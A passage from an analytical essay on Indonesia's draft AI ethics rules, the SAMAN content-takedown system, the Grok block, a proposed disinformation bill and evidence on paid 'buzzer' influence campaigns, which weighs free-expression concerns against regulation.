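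Purbo also wanted Indonesia to process strategic data at home and train Indonesian AI on it. This could conflict with Fahmi's wish to avoid burdening local innovators, because a startup that has to use domestic data centres may pay more than one that can rent computing power anywhere. The extra cost may be justified for health records or the aid database, but it would be hard to justify for the clothing shop.

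Fahmi's reference to "cultural values", again in RRI's paraphrase, is harder to assess because he didn't define them. One harmless and useful reading is that a public chatbot should work for people who speak Javanese or Sundanese, and that its developers should know how Indonesian families live. Kurniawan reports that the government intends to require developers to consider the country's social and cultural context, which could mean no more than this.

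The draft ethics regulation has a broader foundation. Fitrianggraeni and Putri write that its moral basis is Pancasila, the five principles of Indonesia's state ideology, and that ministries should integrate values of social justice and national unity into algorithms. National unity is one of the five principles, and officials could interpret it very broadly. A chatbot's frank account of the independence movement in Papua might conflict with an official's idea of unity even if nothing in it is false.

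The discretion this gives officials depends on where the words appear. They do limited harm in a preamble or in guidance without penalties. If a later law let officials block a service for violating cultural values, companies would have good reason to make their systems avoid any sensitive subject. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by specifying duties, such as testing a system in regional languages, and by leaving general appeals to culture out of the enforceable part.

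### Where the regulations stand in late 2026

The government has missed several of its own target dates. In August 2025, Nezar hoped to finish both regulations by the end of September, according to VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed* (2025). The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025) reported that by October the launch had slipped to early 2026. In February 2026, the ethics regulation was 90 percent complete, according to Kuniawan.

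*Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported in June that Komdigi had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. On 27 July the ministry announced that the drafting was complete, according to *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Yet on 20 October *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (Liputan6, 2026) still described the government as preparing the ethics rules and the roadmap.

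Signing the regulation would change little at first. The January draft gives ministries and sector actors up to two years to prepare to apply the ethics rules, so a regulation that took effect at the end of 2026 might not be fully working until the end of 2028, a year before the next general election is due. Mondaq also notes that the draft contains no full system of licences or sanctions. Noer and Putra think the texts, which date from 2025, are already falling behind the technology, and propose a review every two or three years.

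In September, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and decrees alone were "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology of this importance. Indonesia's 2011 law on lawmaking supports that view, since it allows criminal penalties only in statutes and regional regulations, not in presidential regulations. The government has said it will draft a comprehensive AI law after the presidential regulations. On 18 November 2026, CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026) reported that Laksono's committee had proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, the list of bills that parliament plans to take up. Until such a law passes, the state has to rely on its existing powers over online services. In 2025 it used them to block World App, which was paying people for scans of their eyes, and in January 2026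 it used them to block the chatbot Grok.

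## Paid campaigns, platform duties and freedom of expression

The state's existing powers over online services mostly let officials demand the removal of content or block the service that carries it. These powers are poorly suited to buzzer campaigns, in which every post may be lawful. Regulators can target what a post says, as they do with child abuse images, or they can target hidden coordination, such as concealed payment or one operator running hundreds of accounts. Fahmi's work is mostly about coordination. A rule against hidden coordination would cover a company that secretly pays 500 accounts to repeat something true, but not a retired teacher who shares a false rumour because she believes it.

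### Fahmi's account of buzzers

At an online seminar on 30 September 2021, Fahmi said that buzzing had become a profession. Rahmawati (2021), in *Drone Emprit Founder Dissects Problems Surrounding 'Buzzers'*, reports that he equated buzzers with cyber troops, who use bots and other automation to manipulate opinion on social media. He said that governments, the military, political parties and major industries control networks of influencers, buzzers and teams of fans. These networks can be used to troll or smear opponents and to polarise debate.

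Fahmi wanted more research to expose buzzers because they "hide behind names and hide behind a pattern". "We should show the public that they are attacked by certain buzzers," he said, adding that people should be told which stories are hoaxes. Exposing buzzers requires no new law and removes nobody's post, but it usually happens after a campaign has spread, and it works only if people trust whoever does it. He made these remarks before SAMAN (the government's takedown system), the Grok block and the planned disinformation bill, so he was not judging any of them.

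The 2021 article *The threat of cyber troops* goes further, but Fahmi shares its conclusions with his co-authors Yatun Sastramidjaja, Ward Berenschot and Wijayanto. They used maps and interviews to study five controversies, including the 2019 elections and the weakening of the anti-corruption commission. They found few signs of click farms or big marketing firms. Informal, shifting networks did most of the work, and these seem to have grown out of the "success teams" that run Indonesian election campaigns.

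Both Jokowi and Prabowo used cyber troops in 2019. After Jokowi won and brought Prabowo into his cabinet, the campaigns mostly defended government policy. During the pandemic, several government agencies hired buzzers and influencers to promote a return to normal business. Opposition parties ran campaigns too, but with less money, and the four authors concluded that cyber troops mainly serve the rich and powerful. The interviews make this conclusion more credible than maps alone could. But the team chose large national controversies, mostly about government policy, so the balance may differ in local politics.

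The finding about informal networks also complicates Fahmi's emphasis on automation. A ban on bots would not cover a person running ten accounts by hand or a celebrity paid to post under her own name. The four authors thought that deleting fake accounts would probably not be enough. They asked whether influencers should always disclose payment for political opinions, and whether the government and elected politicians should stop secretly hiring anonymous buzzers. The duty on government would be easier to enforce than the one on influencers, because auditors can inspect public bodies' budgets and contracts.

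### Regulation 5/2020 and SAMAN

Current rules focus on content. Article 9 of Ministerial Regulation 5/2020 requires private online services to ensure that their systems don't contain, facilitate or spread prohibited information. These services must also register with the ministry, which blocked PayPal, Steam and Yahoo in 2022 for failing to register.

SAMAN, the Indonesian acronym for "Content Moderation Compliance System", adds fines for platforms that host users' posts. The communications ministry introduced it in February 2025 under a 2024 decree. Malichatoen (2025) sets out the procedure in *Kepmen Kominfo No. 522*, a policy paper for the Alliance of Independent Journalists. Another ministry, an agency or the police can ask the communications minister to have content removed. The ministry verifies the request and sends the platform a takedown order. A platform that doesn't comply can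 receive up to three warning letters and then a fine. The letters set a deadline of 24 hours for ordinary content and four hours for urgent content.

To set the fine, the ministry multiplies a maximum number of points by six indexes. These include the type of content, the size of the business and "virality", meaning how often people had opened or downloaded the item by the time the ministry asked for its removal. Doubling the virality index therefore doubles the points. This makes sense for an illegal gambling advertisement, since a larger audience means more victims. But with disputed news reports, a platform risks the largest fines by leaving up the most widely read ones. The formula includes no penalty for removing a lawful post, so a cautious company will delete when in doubt.

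Malichatoen fears this kind of self-censorship. The paper also criticises the ministry's sole power to decide on objections and the Press Council's lack of a role, and argues that the definition of prohibited content is too broad. In the pilot phase, sanctions covered pornography, gambling, terrorism, illegal finance and illegal food, drugs and cosmetics. The full system covers anything that any law prohibits.

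The best argument for the system is that there is too much material for courts to hear every case. Alaidrus reports in *Harmful Content or Hard Truths?* that the ministry asked platforms to remove 186,496 items in the first half of 2025, about a thousand a day, and that they processed 76.3 percent of the requests. Mediodecci Lustarini, the official in charge, said the hardest task was balancing "democracy and protection", and she denied that the programme eliminates free speech. But the ministry refused to give Alaidrus a detailed breakdown of what it had moderated, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was political.

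### The Grok block

The government used Regulation 5/2020 for a narrower purpose on 10 January 2026, when it temporarily blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia*, reports that the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, cited the use of Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, had found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that people had apparently made with Grok.

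Two Indonesian experts quoted by Ashri supported the block. One of them, Septiaji Eko Nugroho of the anti-hoax group Mafindo, wanted the government to extend it to other apps that produce fake nudes. Musk called the block censorship. His objection is weak for the images, since a fake nude of a classmate doesn't express an opinion, but stronger for the rest of the chatbot, which people also use for ordinary questions. An order to disable image editing would have been more proportionate, if xAI had been willing to obey it. The block was also incomplete, as Ashri's newspaper, Kompas, could still get answers from Grok two days later.

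### The bill on disinformation and foreign propaganda

In January 2026, a 67-page Law Ministry paper began circulating among journalists and activists. It made the case for a new law against disinformation and foreign propaganda, an idea that came from Prabowo. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, the paper argues that the ITE Law lacks a mechanism to identify and counter influence operations run from abroad. This is a gap because a takedown order may remove a post while leaving its foreign operator free to post it again.

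The law minister, Supratman Andi Agtas, said in March that the bill would target social media and wouldn't restrict the press. Trikarinaputri (2026), in *Anti-disinformation bill to target social media only, says minister*, also quotes him saying it would apply to all types of information, "both domestic and foreign". Covering domestic information weakens the government's case, since a gap in dealing with foreign operations doesn't justify new controls on what Indonesians tell each other. At the time, the ministry was still working on the background paper and had set no deadline for sending a bill to parliament.

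The legal aid foundation YLBHI called the plan unconstitutional and said it was meant to target critics and cut off funding for civil society groups. The background paper gives some grounds for this worry. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, it supports limits on foreign capital in the media and includes a legal principle that could let Indonesia prosecute its citizens for what they say abroad, though the paper says prosecution would be a last resort. Without draft articles, the critics can't know how far the law would reach, but they can reasonably ask who would decide what counts as disinformation. Indonesia at Melbourne adds that the state may be running disinformation campaigns of its own.

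### Who ran the campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Three investigations published in 2026 are relevant to that suspicion. For Amnesty International's *Building Up Imaginary Enemies*, published in May, researchers analysed posts from five platforms, 585 in all, that spread false or misleading claims about activists, journalists and other critics. They looked for copies of the same material using reverse-image searches and the TikTok and Instagram pages that list every video with a given soundtrack, then compared the posting times.

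One campaign began after Andrie Yunus and two other activists protested on 15 March 2025 against a law opening more civilian posts to serving military officers. The next day, an account affiliated with Prabowo's party, Gerindra, posted a video that portrayed them as foreign agents. Between 17 and 19 March, at least 31 accounts that appeared to belong to 27 military units posted the same video, many with identical hashtags. At least 135 public Instagram accounts, mostly anonymous, also posted it. Across three campaigns, Amnesty found accounts that appeared to belong to at least 63 entities linked to the military.

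This is strong evidence of coordination, because dozens of accounts with military insignia are unlikely to post the same video within three days by chance. It is weaker evidence of who gave the orders, because the accounts had no verification badges, the government didn't answer when Amnesty asked whether they were official, and Amnesty acknowledges that its method generally can't identify the people behind a campaign. Amnesty infers an intent to deceive from the coordination and the falsehood together, although some units may have believed the video. Since researchers chose the 585 posts as examples, the number doesn't measure how common such posts are.

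In March 2026, attackers threw acid at Andrie, and investigators arrested four military intelligence officers. Amnesty found that online attacks and offline violence occurred together, but this does not prove that the video led to the assault.

In another investigation, Drone Emprit, Tempo magazine and the news sites Kompas.com, Suara.com and Tribunnews.com examined claims that foreigners were behind the protests of August and September 2025, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported in June. The team found hundreds of posts and online articles, published between 28 August and 9 September, that blamed the American billionaire George Soros and the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation. Nearly half were in foreign languages. The team concluded that pro-Russia and pro-China actors might have been involved.

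"Might" is the right word because posts don't show who paid for them. The investigation was also part of a media programme backed by the European Union, which has its own dispute with Russia over propaganda, and Tempo had itself been accused of being a foreign agent. Both facts make it important for outsiders to check the underlying posts, though neither disproves the findings. Amnesty also found that the Russian state outlet Sputnik amplified claims that foreigners had orchestrated the protests, which gives the findings some support.

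Google reported the largest figures. In a bulletin dated 30 October 2026, it said that between July and September it had removed 19,372 YouTube channels linked to Indonesia as part of its investigations into "coordinated influence operations". The channels supported the government, and a network of 10,134 removed in August also attacked the government's critics. Republika's *Google Ungkap Operasi Buzzer Pro-Pemerintah RI yang Terbesar di Dunia* (2026) puts the total at 19,389, but its monthly figures add up to 19,372. By comparison, Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2024) for the second quarter of 2024 listed the removal of 37 blogs in an Indonesian campaign supporting the ruling party.

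Fahmi told Baharudin and Tehusijarana (2026), in *What the mass purge of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels says*, that the scale of the removals suggested mass production rather than "organic activity by supporters". From Google's reports, he counted 27,516 removals over the five years to September 2026, 99 percent of them after September 2025. That share looks slightly too high. Republika's *Bebersih Buzzer, Google Hapus Puluhan Ribu Akun Pro-Pemerintah RI* (2026) lists 489 removals for the third quarter of 2025, which is 1.8 percent of his total. He may have included September 2025 in the later period, but either way nearly all the removals came in the final year.

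His inference is reasonable, since 10,134 sincere supporters would be unlikely to end up in one network. But it depends on Google having grouped the channels correctly, and the jump could partly reflect better detection. Google didn't name the operators or their funders. Almira (2026) reports in *19.896 Kanal YouTube Pro Pemerintah Ditutup, Komdigi Minta Penjelasan Google* that Google cited its spam policy for the removals. Some of the channels could therefore have belonged to people who mass-produced patriotic videos for advertising income, with no politician paying them.

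The published evidence on paid campaigns points mostly to networks that favour the national government, but Prabowo blames the government's critics. On 14 November he said that "vast sums of money" were funding nightly attacks by buzzers, without saying whose money it was. Critics may well use paid accounts too, and in 2025 Google removed 17 channels critical of the West Java provincial government.

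### A paid influencer, an anonymous critic and a data firm

Three cases, two of them invented, show what disclosure and takedown can each do. In the first, a ministry pays an influencer with two million followers to praise the free school meals programme. Everything she says is true, so a takedown order would have no basis. A "paid for by the ministry" label would let viewers know about the payment and leave her free to speak. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because she uses her own name and the ministry has a record of the payment. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a free trip or a promised contract counts as payment.

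In the second, a teacher posts anonymously that the meals made pupils at her school ill. Nobody pays her, so a rule on paid posts wouldn't cover her. A rule requiring every political account to reveal its owner would probably silence her, especially since Baharudin and Tehusijarana describe reports of home visits and pressure to delete sensitive posts. A takedown system would also endanger her if officials could call her claim false before anyone had tested the food. Even a rule limited to payment could hurt her if she had to prove that she was unpaid, so whoever accuses her of being a buzzer should have to prove it.

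The third case is a real one from June 2025, when the data visualisation company Perupadata published a post about the mass rapes, mostly of Chinese Indonesian women, during the 1998 riots. The post contrasted a quotation from the culture minister, Fadli Zon, who had questioned whether the rapes happened, with a report by the National Commission on Violence Against Women. The communications ministry then demanded through X that Perupadata take the post down. According to Alaidrus, another government institution had complained about it, and Mediodecci said such posts touched on "sensitive issues of race, religion and ethnicity".

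Requiring disclosure would add nothing here, because Perupadata published under its own name and cited its source. The takedown demand is hard to defend. Mentioning the ethnicity of victims isn't the same as inciting hatred against them, and the post contradicted a member of the government that wanted it removed. The post also fell outside the categories of SAMAN's pilot phase, although the decree lets the ministry order removals beyond them. The ministry didn't disclose its specific reason. Imam Safingi, the company's founder, refused to comply and had heard nothing further when Alaidrus wrote. He could refuse partly because X passed the demand on to him. A platform facing a large fine might have deleted the post instead.

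### Who could police the networks

People who hide their names will ignore a duty to disclose payment, just as they will ignore a duty to label AI-made content. To reach anonymous networks, the law would have to place duties on the people who commission campaigns or on the platforms. Platforms can see login records, and sometimes payment details, that Drone Emprit can't. They can also remove a network for running thousands of fake accounts without deciding whether the posts are true.

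That gives private companies a great deal of power, and Google's removals show the problem. After meeting the company on 19 November 2026, the ministry asked Google for a written account of its methods. The Straits Times' *Indonesia asks Google to clarify removal of 19,000 YouTube channels, ministry says* (2026) reports that the request covered the review process, error rates and how Google located the operators. Google told Reuters that it enforces its policies regardless of political viewpoint. According to the ministry, the company's representatives conceded that the bulletin did not explain enough.

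The ministry's questions were good ones, even though the removed channels had supported the government, and they also apply to SAMAN. Mediodecci, who asked Google for its detection methods and error rates, oversees SAMAN, and the ministry had refused to release the programme's detailed figures. If Google and the ministry published anonymised samples of what they removed, researchers such as Fahmi could check whether the networks were real and whether the takedown orders were lawful. This would extend the remedy he proposed in 2021, public exposure, to Google and the ministry.

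The government has a deeper conflict of interest when the suspected buzzers support it. The 2021 interviews indicated that state agencies had hired buzzers under Jokowi, and Amnesty's evidence suggests that military units joined in smears under Prabowo. Neither proves that the communications ministry runs or protects such campaigns. But the ministry would have to investigate the armed forces, the governing party or other ministries, and the president can dismiss its minister. An independent body or a court would be better placed to handle political cases, while the ministry could keep handling the gambling and pornography cases that make up much of its work.

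Under Malichatoen's proposal, the Press Council would review journalistic content before any sanction. This would protect newspapers that meet professional standards, but a data company such as Perupadata might not qualify, and the anonymous teacher certainly wouldn't.
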